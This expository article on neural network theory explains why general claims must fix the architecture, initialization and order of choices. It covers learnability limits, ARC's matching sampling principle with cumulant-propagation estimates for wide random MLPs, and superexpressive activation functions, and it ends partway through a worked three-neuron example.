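# Why precise claims about neural networks exclude some architectures

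## What a precise claim about neural networks has to specify

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a simple unit, the neuron, and many adjustable numbers. Researchers make general claims about these networks, for example that a network of a given size can represent a given function, that training will or will not find that function, or that very wide networks behave in a simple way. To prove or refute such a claim, a researcher has to state exactly which networks it covers. Even then, someone can often build a peculiar network that fits the definition but breaks the claim, though nobody would use that network in practice. Theorists respond by adding conditions that exclude such pathological networks, but it is then an open question how many of the networks in practical use satisfy those conditions.

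### A network with six weights

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two neurons in the middle and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ -x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = 0.5\,h_1 + 1\,h_2$$

The weights (or parameters) are the six numbers 1, −1, −1, 1, 0.5 and 1. The architecture is what we fix before choosing the weights: how many neurons there are, which feeds which, and what operation each performs. The activation function here is ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The two middle neurons form a hidden layer of width 2, and the network has two layers because it has two layers of weights. When every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, as here, the network is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

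Suppose the goal is to output 1 when exactly one of two input bits is set, and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 0) the network gives $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ and $y = 0.5$, but the right answer is 1. A loss function turns the error into a number to minimize. With squared error the loss is $(0.5 - 1)^2 = 0.25$.

Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of the step. At a rate of 0.1, the output weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and the weight from $x_1$ into the first neuron goes from 1 to 1.05. To first order, the other four weights don't affect the output for this input, so they don't change. The output is now 0.6 × 1.05 = 0.63 and the loss is about 0.14. Repeating this with one example at a time is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Full gradient descent averages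 the gradient over all the data before each step.

The six starting numbers are the initialization. This example uses hand-picked values to keep the arithmetic short, but practitioners usually draw initial values at random. For example, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the width.

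A network is distinct from the function it computes. Doubling the two weights into the first hidden neuron and halving the weight out of it gives the network different weights but leaves the function unchanged. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in $W^{s,p}$ norms* (2019) makes this distinction in its definitions, and the distinction can affect what a theorem means. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that, for a certain shallow architecture, no algorithm can perfectly minimize the loss. This result concerns the weights and leaves open whether an algorithm can approximate the function they compute.

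The meaning of "architecture" also varies. In *Computability of Optimizers*, it means a number of layers and a width for each. The 2019 paper on ReLU networks uses a pattern of zeros and ones that marks which connections exist, including those that skip layers. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, allow any wiring without loops, and their choice of initialization includes the wiring as well as the starting weights. *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 research post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses a much broader definition: any family of functions with adjustable parameters, even a universal Turing machine whose "weights" are the text of a program. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also treats the problem of counting solutions to random logic formulas as an architecture. A claim about "all architectures"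 may therefore cover lists of layer widths or every computer program with a time limit.

### What a claim leaves free

Even with the architecture settled, a claim about networks ranges over several other things. The table lists seven, with their values in the small example and one way to exploit each if the claim doesn't limit it.

| Choice | In the example | What an adversary can pick |
|---|---|---|
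| Activation function | ReLU | A function designed so that a few neurons can imitate almost any other function |
| Size | 2 hidden neurons, 6 weights | Enough neurons to store every answer separately |
| Precision of the weights | At most two decimal places | One weight whose digits encode a whole table |
| Initialization | Set by hand | Weights that already compute the target |
| Training rule | One example at a time, rate 0.1 | So many steps that training succeeds by luck |
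| Data | Pairs of bits | A distribution with all its probability on a single input |
| Target function | "Exactly one bit is set" | A constant, which is trivial, or a function built to be hard |

A claim about all neural networks must hold even for the worst network anyone could choose. We can therefore treat every choice the claim leaves unlimited as if an adversary had made it to make the claim false.

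Abbe and Sandon prove that full gradient descent with a little random noise cannot learn a function drawn at random from certain families, whatever the wiring and the starting weights. Their theorem requires that the number of connections, the number of steps, the learning rate and the size of the derivatives grow only polynomially with the number of inputs $n$ (like $n^3$, not $2^n$), and that the noise is not too small. They then argue that each bound is needed by describing what a designer could do without it. With unlimited connections, the designer can build a separate section of the network for every function in the family. With unlimited steps, the weights can drift until they happen to land near the target. An enormous learning rate can compensate for the target's tiny effect on the averaged gradient, and unbounded derivatives can do the same in a different way. Without noise, the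 designer can balance parts of the network on local maxima, so that minute early changes grow over time. Checking each condition this way is useful because a condition may be unnecessary if nobody can say what would go wrong without it.

A precise claim has to specify the order in which the network and the target function are chosen, as well as the limits on each choice. "Neural networks can compute anything" could mean any of three claims. "For every target function, some network computes it" lets the network depend on the target. "Some network computes every target function" is false, because a network with fixed weights computes only one function. An intermediate claim is that a single architecture can compute every target function if the weights are chosen for each target. Whether that is reasonable depends on the activation function and the precision of the weights.

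### Two ways to fail

A contrived network can make a claim false. Double descent is the observation that a model's error on new data often falls as the model grows, rises near the point where it can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) presents a general hypothesis, labelled informal, for any data distribution and any training procedure based on neural networks. Well past the point where the model can just fit its training data, error on new data should fall as capacity increases, where capacity is the largest number of examples the procedure can fit with almost no training error.

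Taken literally, the double descent hypothesis has an easy counterexample. Consider a procedure that trains an ordinary network to sort pictures into two classes, then adds neurons that memorize the training pictures with their labels and reverse the ordinary network's answer on every other picture. This procedure fits any number of examples, provided no picture appears with two different labels, so its capacity is as large as the definition allows. On new pictures, it is wrong wherever the ordinary network was right. Nobody who studies double descent has such a procedure in mind, but the hypothesis includes it by covering "any training procedure".

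A contrived network can also make a claim true without making it informative about training. "Some network computes this function after training" is true of every efficiently computable function because, as Abbe and Sandon remark, a designer who knows the function can set the network to express it in advance.

Both failures occur because the claim allows any architecture. One odd network is enough to disprove a claim about all networks or to prove a claim that some network exists. Claims that mix "all" and "some" can fail in both ways and are the hardest to check by eye.

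### A working procedure

The checks that follow from this fit in six steps:

1. Write the claim with its quantifiers ("for all", "there is") in order.
2. Try the known pathological constructions on it.
3. If one of them works, find the free choice that it used.
4. Restrict that choice, and as little else as possible.
5. Check that the repaired claim still has content.
6. Check which real models it covers.

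ARC's post illustrates the first five steps with a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which concerns a network's average output over random inputs. The obvious way to estimate that average is to run the network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and take the mean. Smaller $\varepsilon$ means more runs and a smaller error. ARC conjectures that a method based on the network's internal structure can always do as well. In the first version, for every architecture there is an estimator; for every setting of the weights there is an explanation, no longer than a constant multiple of the length of the weights; and for every $\varepsilon$ the estimator, given the weights and the explanation, matches sampling in both time and error. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it never relies on the assumption that unseen inputs behave like the ones already tried.

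The weak point is that the explanation is chosen after the weights. It can therefore depend on them in any way, and can simply contain the average for the estimator to copy out. ARC noticed this and restricted the choice of explanation by giving the network a second input, a context, and requiring the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. The explanation is chosen before the context, so to give the estimator answers to copy, it would have to contain a separate one for each context, and there are far too many to fit unless the contexts are very short. ARC deliberately did not require accuracy on every context. A context could encode a worst-case program that an explanation chosen earlier would not help with, and the claim would then require too much.

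The repaired statement still contains the word "mechanistic", which has no formal definition, as ARC also acknowledges in a later post. Wu and colleagues have since proved a version of the statement for one class of networks. Their basic theorem gives an estimation procedure with mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, which ordinary sampling already achieves. The theorem is interesting only because its procedure takes no samples, which the formal statement leaves out. In their second theorem, when $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$, the time drops to order $n/\varepsilon^2$. This is a factor of $n$ better than sampling, so the second theorem has content however one understands "mechanistic".

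Both theorems assume a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, weights drawn from independent normal distributions, and width going to infinity. Their guarantee holds on average over those random weights, not for every network. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the improved versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 with four hidden layers, but with eight they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. Wu and colleagues list as open problems very deep networks, narrow networks, adversarially chosen networks, and trained networks, which are the ones people use.

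### What "natural" leaves undecided

Many researchers don't specify which architectures a claim covers, and write instead that it should hold for "natural", "realistic" or "reasonable" ones. This is appealing because a researcher may know that certain constructions break a conjecture, be unable to list them all, and still be fairly confident that it holds for the networks engineers build. But without a criterion for what counts as natural, the researcher can dismiss any counterexample as unnatural, so nothing could refute the claim.

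Mathematicians also have trouble defining "natural". *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength* (2022), by the set theorist Joel David Hamkins, describes how people claim to know naturalness when they see it, but have no formal account of it and sometimes change their verdicts over time. Hamkins observes that natural examples often seem to be the ones that are easy to describe. Ease of description is a poor test for networks. The procedure that memorizes its training pictures and reverses every other answer took two sentences to describe, while a complete description of a commercial language model would take many volumes for the weights alone.

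Another way to specify which networks a claim covers is by common use, but such definitions date quickly. In the 2019 paper on ReLU networks, a network is "standard" if connections run only between neighbouring layers, because the literature uses such networks more often. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, have connections that skip layers throughout, so they are not standard by that definition.

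The word "natural" also leaves unclear which of the seven choices it applies to. A network can have ordinary wiring but absurd weights, or ordinary weights but an absurd training rule. Independent random weights are natural at the start of training but useless in a trained network, so whether the theorems of Wu and colleagues concern natural networks depends on the stage of training. *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics* (2013), a philosophical study of how mathematicians defend their definitions, points out that a vague idea can have several formal versions, none clearly the best. There is therefore little reason to expect a single correct definition of a natural architecture. A restriction that excludes networks with answers hidden in the digits of their weights may still allow networks with answers built into their wiring, so each claim needs a restriction that rules out its own counterexample.

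## First check: a network with the answer built in

Suppose someone claims that no neural network can learn a certain function. Anyone who knows the function can try to refute the claim by choosing weights that already compute it. The two-input network from the previous section needs only one change. Raise its first output weight from 0.5 to 1, and the output becomes

$$y = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2) + \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1) = |x_1 - x_2|$$

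This is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is set and 0 otherwise, as required. The loss is therefore zero on every input, so gradient descent never changes the weights. The network still computes the target after training, and the claim doesn't exclude networks that already computed it before training.

The trick works for any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits. Give each of the $2^n$ possible inputs its own hidden neuron, which computes $\max(0, 1 - d)$, where $d$ is the number of bits in which the network's input differs from the neuron's own. Each neuron outputs 1 on its own input and 0 on every other, so the designer can write the correct answers into the output weights. With 30 bits this takes over a billion neurons, so a limit on size would rule it out. But a polynomial limit on size doesn't rule out building in the answer if the target is easy to compute. Abbe and Sandon cite a known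 result that if a program computes a yes-or-no function in time $T(n)$, then some network of size on the order of $T(n)^2$ expresses it. A program that takes $n^2$ steps becomes a network of size around $n^4$, which is still polynomial.

So Abbe and Sandon call it "not meaningful" to ask whether a network of polynomial size can learn a known function when the designer also chooses the starting weights. They put two other questions in its place:

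1. Can a network learn a given function from a random initialization, or from one chosen without regard to the function?
2. Can a network learn an unknown function from a known family, if the designer may choose the initialization?

Building the answer into a network requires knowing the target and choosing the weights, so it doesn't work if the target is unknown or the weights are initialized randomly.

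### The order of the choices

Parity functions show how much the order matters. A parity function computes whether an odd or even number of chosen input bits are set. There are four parity functions on two input bits, because we can choose neither bit, the first, the second or both.

A network with fixed weights can match only one of the four, but we can work out how often the best preset network is right if the target is a random choice among them and no training takes place. On the input (0, 0), every parity function gives "even", so the network can always be right. On each of the other three inputs, two of the functions give "odd" and two give "even", so any fixed answer is right half the time. The best possible average accuracy is therefore $(1 + 3 \times \tfrac12)/4 = 5/8$. The same argument for $n$ bits gives

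$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2^{n+1}}$$

At 30 bits, the best preset network beats a coin toss by less than one part in two billion.

Abbe and Sandon's standard for success rules out that sort of advantage. After training, the network must predict the label of a fresh input. Its accuracy, averaged over the random input and the random target, must exceed one half by a margin that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. They describe this as arguably the weakest requirement one could set, which makes a proof of failure stronger. A preset network can't meet it for parities, so a network that does must have learned something from its training examples.

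A designer can still get around the second question if the family is too small. If the family has only one member, the designer can build the answer into the network as before, so a claim of this kind also has to say how varied the family is. Even with a large family, a designer can build in a learning procedure instead of an answer, which matters for claims about gradient descent.

For symmetric families, if the answer to the second question is no, so is the answer to the first. Suppose no initialization lets a network learn the parity of a randomly chosen set of bits. An initialization with independent random weights treats all the input bits alike, so it can't work better for one set than for another of the same size. It must therefore also fail on a typical fixed set. This is why Abbe and Sandon focus on the second question, although practitioners mostly work in the setting of the first.

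### The matching sampling principle in its first form

ARC's matching sampling principle had the same loophole in a less obvious place. The answer was built into an explanation that accompanies the network, and the network itself could be ordinary.

Write $M$ for an architecture, $\theta$ for its weights and $M_\theta(x)$ for the output on an input $x$ of $n$ random bits. In ARC's first version, the estimator $G_M$ receives the weights, an explanation $\pi$ that may depend on them, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. It must be "mechanistic", run in time $O(\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)/\varepsilon^2)$ and satisfy

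$$\big(G_M(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$$

Both bounds come from sampling. The mean of $N$ independent samples has an expected squared error equal to the variance divided by $N$. With $N = 1/\varepsilon^2$, this error equals the right-hand side of the error bound, and sampling takes $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network. If a network outputs 0 or 1 and averages 0.49, but a rough analysis predicts 0.5, about 10,000 samples will reveal the difference, since the typical error is then around 0.005. The estimator has to be as accurate as sampling in the same time.

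ARC limits the explanation's length to a constant multiple of the weights' length for two reasons. It eventually wants to learn the explanation alongside the weights, which is practical only if the two are similar in size. ARC also thinks it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to contain much more structure than its length.

If the network outputs 0 or 1, its average is a whole number divided by $2^n$, and that whole number fits in $n + 1$ binary digits. A network that uses all its inputs has at least $n$ weights, so the answer still fits easily within this limit. Only the requirement that the estimator be "mechanistic", which is undefined, could rule out copying the answer with zero error and almost no computation.

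Changing the order of the existing choices wouldn't help. If the explanation came before the weights, it couldn't describe them, and the principle would lose its point. With the random context $c$ that ARC added instead, the error bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c, x)]\big]$$

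Suppose the network has a million weights and the explanation has room for a million stored averages, one per context. If the context is 20 bits long, there are about a million contexts, and storing the averages still works. If it is 100 bits long, the table covers roughly one context in $10^{24}$. The error is averaged over all contexts, so the stored answers make no noticeable difference to it. To do better, an explanation has to compress the full table into something from which the estimator can work out the averages. This is close to what ARC means by structure. In an appendix to the same post, ARC suggests that whatever would mislead an estimator about a network should also allow a shorter description of the network.

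### Why "all architectures" includes every program

ARC defines "architecture" broadly instead of trying to repair the principle by excluding odd ones. Its definition includes even a universal Turing machine, a fixed machine that runs its "weights" as a program. ARC cuts each program off after a million steps because some would otherwise never stop.

This case is as hard as all the others together, because an estimator that works for the universal machine would also work for other architectures. For any architecture $M$ with weights $\theta$, we can write a program that contains $\theta$ and a fixed description of how $M$ uses it. The program is longer than $\theta$ only by a constant that depends on $M$. If it finishes within the time limit, we can estimate the average output of $M_\theta$ by giving the program to the universal estimator. So an adversary gains little by looking for a strange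 architecture to break the principle.

The resulting claim is very strong, and it applies to a program that tests whether numbers are prime as much as to a language model. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with chess. If the general conjecture is right, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning from the rules and each network's strategic strengths and weaknesses, without having the networks play. They add that the estimator must know how training or selection produced the weights.

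That condition is partly a response to cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn anything from the scrambled code except what the program does on each input. ARC concedes that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. This doesn't contradict the principle as stated, which only requires that a suitable explanation exist, but nobody could find that explanation by looking at the weights.

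### The average-case and "train and explain" versions

In the average-case version, the weights serve as the context, and the estimator has to match sampling on average over random weights. No one can build in the answer, because the weights are random and no one supplies a separate explanation. One early success was a method for random half-spaces, which estimates the chance that a random vector points to the positive side of all $k$ given random directions. ARC has extended that method to the permanents of random matrices and to the chance that a random logic formula is true.

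The "train and explain" version is meant for trained networks. A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$, which determines the initialization and the order of the data, into weights. For every such $T$, there must be an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same seed into an explanation and takes at most a constant multiple of $T$'s time. The error bound holds on average over seeds and contexts. This version therefore requires that an explanation can be found in a reasonable amount of time by following training as it happens.

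| Version | Where the weights come from | The explanation | Error bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Any weights, including the worst | Any short string, chosen after the weights | For each network |
| With contexts | Any weights, including the worst | Any short string, chosen before the context | On average over contexts |
| Average-case | A random draw | None | On average over weights |
| Train and explain | A training algorithm with a random seed | The output of an algorithm about as fast as training | On average over seeds and contexts |

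The time limit on the explaining algorithm $E$ can block a built-in answer even without contexts. If "training" only draws random weights, it takes about as many steps as running the network once, since each run uses every weight once. $E$ therefore has time to try only a handful of inputs, and can't measure the average accurately enough to pass it on. A long training run gives $E$ much more time, so the contexts are then needed to block the built-in answer.

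ARC allows the explanation to assert something close to an answer in one case. Imagine a training algorithm that tries huge numbers of random weights and keeps the set whose average output is furthest from what its structure suggests, purely by luck. An explaining algorithm that tracked the search could detect that the weights are unlucky, but it couldn't give a short proof. ARC lets it assert this without proof, and lets the estimator accept the assertion. A version in which the estimator can check every assertion would need more time, by a factor equal to the length of the weights. ARC prefers the unverified version, partly because it doesn't expect the extra time to be practical. It admits that this choice is slightly at odds with its view that explanations should describe structure and leave out accidents. Even in the repaired principle, the boundary between pointing out structure and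 stating the answer is not completely sharp.

### What "mechanistic" is meant to rule out

Without the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic, the principle of matching sampling would be trivial. An estimator could ignore the explanation, run the network on random inputs and still meet the other two conditions, at least on average over its own draws.

Suppose we give each whole number the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and we want to estimate the average value for the numbers up to $2^{30}$, about a billion. We check 1,000 of them, and their values add up to 40. A sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. The mechanistic estimator that ARC describes starts by assuming that the values average zero and that the value of one number is no evidence about the value of another. It therefore keeps its estimate of zero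 for every number it hasn't checked, divides 40 by $2^{30}$, and estimates an average of about 0.00000004.

The two methods differ in what they infer about the numbers they haven't checked. Banning randomness wouldn't separate them, because both can choose the 1,000 numbers at random. ARC's rule is that an estimator mustn't assume unseen inputs behave like the ones already tried, and ARC spells out several applications. An estimator mustn't assume that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs. It mustn't assume that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated on 100 samples, even if the samples came from a mechanistically calculated model of an earlier layer. It also mustn't build a very complicated object out of the network, sample that object 100 times and trust the result.

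These rules exclude particular ways of bringing sampling back in, but they seem ad hoc and don't tell an outsider how to classify a new algorithm. Hilton (2025) acknowledged this in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, when someone in the audience asked what the word meant. He replied that ARC by then met very few edge cases and could classify most algorithms with some confidence, but not in a way that anyone else could check. He also said that defining the term was a big part of the project.

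### Estimating the average output of a wide random network

The largest case ARC has worked out publicly is the average-case version for multilayer perceptrons, the subject of the 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues. The networks have the same width $n$ at every layer, including the input and output. The weights are random, but the estimator is given them and has to approximate that particular network's average output over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. Most theory about very wide networks instead averages over random weights for a fixed input.

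The method, cumulant propagation, summarizes the neurons' values with statistics called cumulants and tracks these through the network. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values' distribution is from normal.

The small network that computes $|x_1 - x_2|$ illustrates the idea, because we can find its mean output without running it on any inputs. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables, then $x_1 - x_2$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. The average of $\max(0, z)$ for a variable $z$ with this distribution is $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.564$. Both hidden neurons have this average, so the mean output is $2/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 1.128$.

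A second hidden layer makes the average harder to estimate. Suppose a new neuron receives the sum of the first two and applies ReLU again. The sum is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the true average is still 1.128. But a method that keeps only means, variances and covariances treats the sum as a normal variable with mean 1.128 and variance 0.727, which can be negative. Its estimate is therefore 1.165, about 3% too high. Third- and higher-order cumulants contain the information that would reduce the error.

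In general, the method alternates between two steps. At a layer of weights, it updates the cumulants with an exact formula. At an activation function, it expands the function in a series of polynomials suited to the normal distribution, keeps the leading terms, and drops all cumulants above some order $K$. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this pattern more generally as alternating between exact deduction and simplification, where the simplification keeps the description from growing exponentially.

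The method is more accurate in wide networks because each neuron adds up many terms with random weights, so its value is close to normal and the cumulants the method drops are small. The mean squared error shrinks like $1/n^K$. But the required computation grows quickly with $K$. At width 256, a full table of third-order cumulants has about 17 million entries and a fourth-order table has over 4 billion, before using symmetry to reduce them. Wu and colleagues found a factorized way to store the highest-order table that cuts the running time by a factor of about $n$, which gives their method its theoretical advantage over sampling.

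The simplest version of the algorithm doesn't work. The covariance between two different neurons is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, but a neuron's covariance with itself doesn't shrink as the network widens. If the algorithm ignores this difference when dropping terms, its error stays roughly constant as width grows. Wu and colleagues therefore treat cumulants that repeat a neuron separately. When they removed the corrections for repeated neurons in an experiment, the error stopped falling with width, as their analysis had predicted.

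They tested the method on ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256 with two hidden layers, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same amount of arithmetic, far more than in the deeper networks. They conjecture that the error grows with the number of layers $L$ roughly as $(L/n)^K$, so a deeper network needs more width for the same accuracy. Sampling with evenly spread inputs improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most 10.

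The advantage was also large for rare events. In one test, the final output was 1 if a neuron's value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average was the small probability that the value exceeded 3. With a budget of 5,695 samples, sampling is useless for probabilities far below 1 in 5,695. On a similar budget, cumulant propagation estimated probabilities of about two in a million, a hundred times smaller than 1 in 5,695, with a relative error under 30%.

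These comparisons count arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the paper, notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because the team did not seriously try to optimize them for real hardware.

### Why the result doesn't extend to trained networks

Dropping high-order cumulants is safe only if they are small, and a designer can easily make them large. Take three values that are each +1 or −1, where the first two are independent coin tosses and the third is their product. All the means and covariances are zero, so a method with $K = 2$ gives the same result for them as for three independent coin tosses. But the product of all three is always 1, whereas for independent tosses it would average 0. The designer can defeat any fixed $K$ by using $K + 1$ values in which the last is the product of the others,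 which is the parity function again.

Training may produce such arrangements too. The Alignment Research Center expects particular high-order cumulants to become much more important in trained networks, and suspects that an explanation would have to include which ones to track. Wu and colleagues used gradient descent on the mechanistic estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random networks, and the trained network stops being random once training begins.

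The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares explaining a random network to the first step of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The remaining task is to update the explanation after each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder. ARC describes even the small trained networks in its *AlgZoo* collection, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as challenging test cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. Commercial language models have billions of parameters or more.

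### Whether anyone could refute the principle

A sceptic can object that a principle with an undefined term can't be wrong. If the values in the number-theory example did lean towards +1, the mechanistic estimator would be far off, but ARC wouldn't count this against the principle. It would hold that some further argument explains the lean, and that the estimator would work if given that argument as advice. Any estimator's failure can be attributed to a missing explanation in the same way.

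To refute the principle, someone would have to show that for some architecture, no mechanistic estimator is good enough. The usual way to show this is to prove that no algorithm can meet the time and error bounds, but that can't work here because sampling meets them. The proof would have to rule out mechanistic algorithms without ruling out sampling, which requires a definition that separates the two.

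The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to make the statement "formal enough to guide our research". Later work supports this limited claim. The principle gave Wu and colleagues a target of matching sampling's error in the same amount of time, and ARC credits that target with leading them to the corrections for repeated neurons. Anyone can check their theorems and measurements without settling what "mechanistic" means. The principle is useful for finding theorems, but that doesn't answer the objection that no result could count against it.

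Claims that a method will beat sampling by a stated amount are easier to refute. The claim "For wide random networks, some algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor of $n$" has no undefined terms, and a proof that every algorithm needs more time would have refuted it. A similar claim about trained networks would be just as easy to refute if it named the architecture, the training algorithm and the margin.

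*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's executive director, describes the research programme as a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". The director sees a significant chance of learning within 6 to 12 months if it is going to fail. The post divides the bet into two claims. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he puts at less than even odds. Work over that period can only test the second claim. If ARC spends a year looking for explanations of small trained networks and finds none, it will have good reason to change its plans, but the explanations might still exist.

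## Claims about size: activation functions that let a few neurons compute anything

A designer can build an answer into a network's weights only if they know the target function. If they also choose the activation function, they can build in the answers for all target functions at once. Such an activation function is a counterexample to the seemingly obvious claim that a network needs more neurons to approximate functions more accurately.

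The claim holds for the usual activation functions, and the number of neurons needed grows steeply as the allowed error shrinks. *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) cites a lower bound for one hidden layer of ReLU or sigmoid neurons (the sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1). Suppose $N$ neurons are enough to approximate every function in a standard class of smooth functions of $d$ inputs, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere. Then $N \log N$ must grow at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-d}$. With ten inputs, halving the error multiplies this bound by 1,024. But the bound depends on the activation function, which the general claim doesn't restrict.

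### Storing every function in the activation function

The counterexample is simplest with one input between 0 and 1. Polynomials with rational coefficients can approximate any continuous function on this interval as closely as we like, and we can arrange them all in an infinite list $p_1, p_2, p_3, \dots$ The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) builds an activation function $\sigma$ by placing a copy of $p_1$ between 2 and 3, a copy of $p_2$ between 4 and 5, and so on, with straight lines in the gaps. To approximate a target, we find a polynomial $p_i$ that is close enough and use a single neuron:

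$$y = \sigma(x + 2i)$$

We can get better accuracy by looking further along the list. This changes only $2i$, which is a bias, a weight that the neuron adds to its input.

Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus published a version in 1999 with a more ordinary-looking activation function, which is smooth, always increasing, and rises from 0 to 1 like the sigmoid. As Shen, Yang and Zhang (2021) explain in *Deep Network Approximation*, each stored function occupies its own stretch of the curve, scaled and tilted so that the whole curve keeps rising, and a network with three neurons can undo the tilt. Restricting the claim to smooth, increasing and bounded activation functions therefore wouldn't rule out this construction.

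For several inputs, Maiorov and Pinkus use a theorem of Kolmogorov's that reduces continuous functions of many variables to functions of one variable. As Yarotsky (2021) restates their result in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, the network for $d$ inputs has $6d + 3$ neurons in the second hidden layer, each with its own group of $3d$ neurons in the first. The stated total was $9d + 3$, or 21 neurons for two inputs. Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026) point out in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* that this total includes only one of the groups of $3d$ neurons. Counting all of them gives 15 × 6 + 15 = 105 neurons for two inputs.

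*On the approximation by single hidden layer feedforward neural networks* (2017) notes that Maiorov and Pinkus didn't suggest constructing their activation function. The 2017 paper's team had earlier built a version that a computer can evaluate, but had trouble calculating the weights even for relatively simple target functions.

### Simple formulas with the same power

Yarotsky gets a similar result with familiar functions, which answers the objection that an infinite list of joined polynomials is hardly an activation function. He calls a set of activation functions superexpressive if, for each number of inputs, one fixed architecture can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy by changing only the weights. He proves that sine and arcsine together are superexpressive. The floor function, which rounds down to a whole number, is also superexpressive when combined with, for example,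 the exponential function.

The proof relies on repetition, not on anything stored in these functions in advance. Suppose we want a single number $s$ such that the fractional part of $s$ is 0.5 and the fractional part of $\sqrt2\,s$ is 0.1. Setting $s = 1.5$ gives 0.5 and 0.121, and $s = 42.5$ gives 0.5 and 0.104. Since $\sqrt2$ is irrational, we can get as close as we like to any pair of targets by searching through larger values of $s$. The same is true of $N$ targets with $N$ suitable multipliers. Yarotsky's network cuts the input range into small pieces, numbers them, and turns each number into a multiplier. It then uses one weight $s$ to make the fractional parts match the target function on all the pieces at once.

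Finding $s$ is difficult. For 16 fractional parts, only about one value of $s$ in $10^{27}$ puts them all within 0.01 of their targets. Yarotsky remarks that the search is infeasible even for a fairly small number of pieces.

Shen and colleagues achieve the same with one simple activation function, which they call EUAF (elementary universal activation function). For positive inputs it is a triangular wave between 0 and 1, and for negative inputs the smooth curve $x/(1 + |x|)$. They prove that 11 hidden layers of width $36d(2d+1)$ are enough to approximate any continuous function of $d$ inputs to any accuracy. With ten inputs this means 83,160 neurons. The function is continuous and easy to compute, so it works in ordinary training software, and in their experiments it did better than ReLU. But they warn that the weights in their theorem may need a precision that grows exponentially with the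 number of inputs, which they call the "curse of memory". They also leave open whether training could find such weights.

The naive claim also fails when a network must approximate the target's slopes as well as its values. *Sobolev Approximation by Fixed-Size Neural Networks with Arbitrary Accuracy* (2026) proves that EUAF networks of fixed size can do both for sufficiently smooth targets.

### A network with three neurons, step by step

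Cheng and colleagues showed that $d + 1$ hidden neurons are enough for $d$ inputs, and that $d$ neurons are not enough when $d$ is at least 2. Their network has $d$ neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second. They give a formula for every weight, so we can work through an example by hand.

Take the average of two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1.

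First we cut the square of possible inputs into cells. We multiply each input by 3 and round down, which gives two whole numbers $m_1$ and $m_2$ from 0 to 3. (The value 3 occurs only when an input is exactly 1, so some cells are just edges.) There are 16 cells, each with an address $r = m_1 + 4m_2$ between 0 and 15.

Next, for each cell, we round the value of $f$ at the lower left corner down to a multiple of a quarter. The construction allows for values between −1 and 1, so we code each value as the number of quarters above −1. The code 4 then stands for 0, and 8 stands for 1.

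| | $m_1 = 0$ | $m_1 = 1$ | $m_1 = 2$ | $m_1 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_2 = 0$ | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
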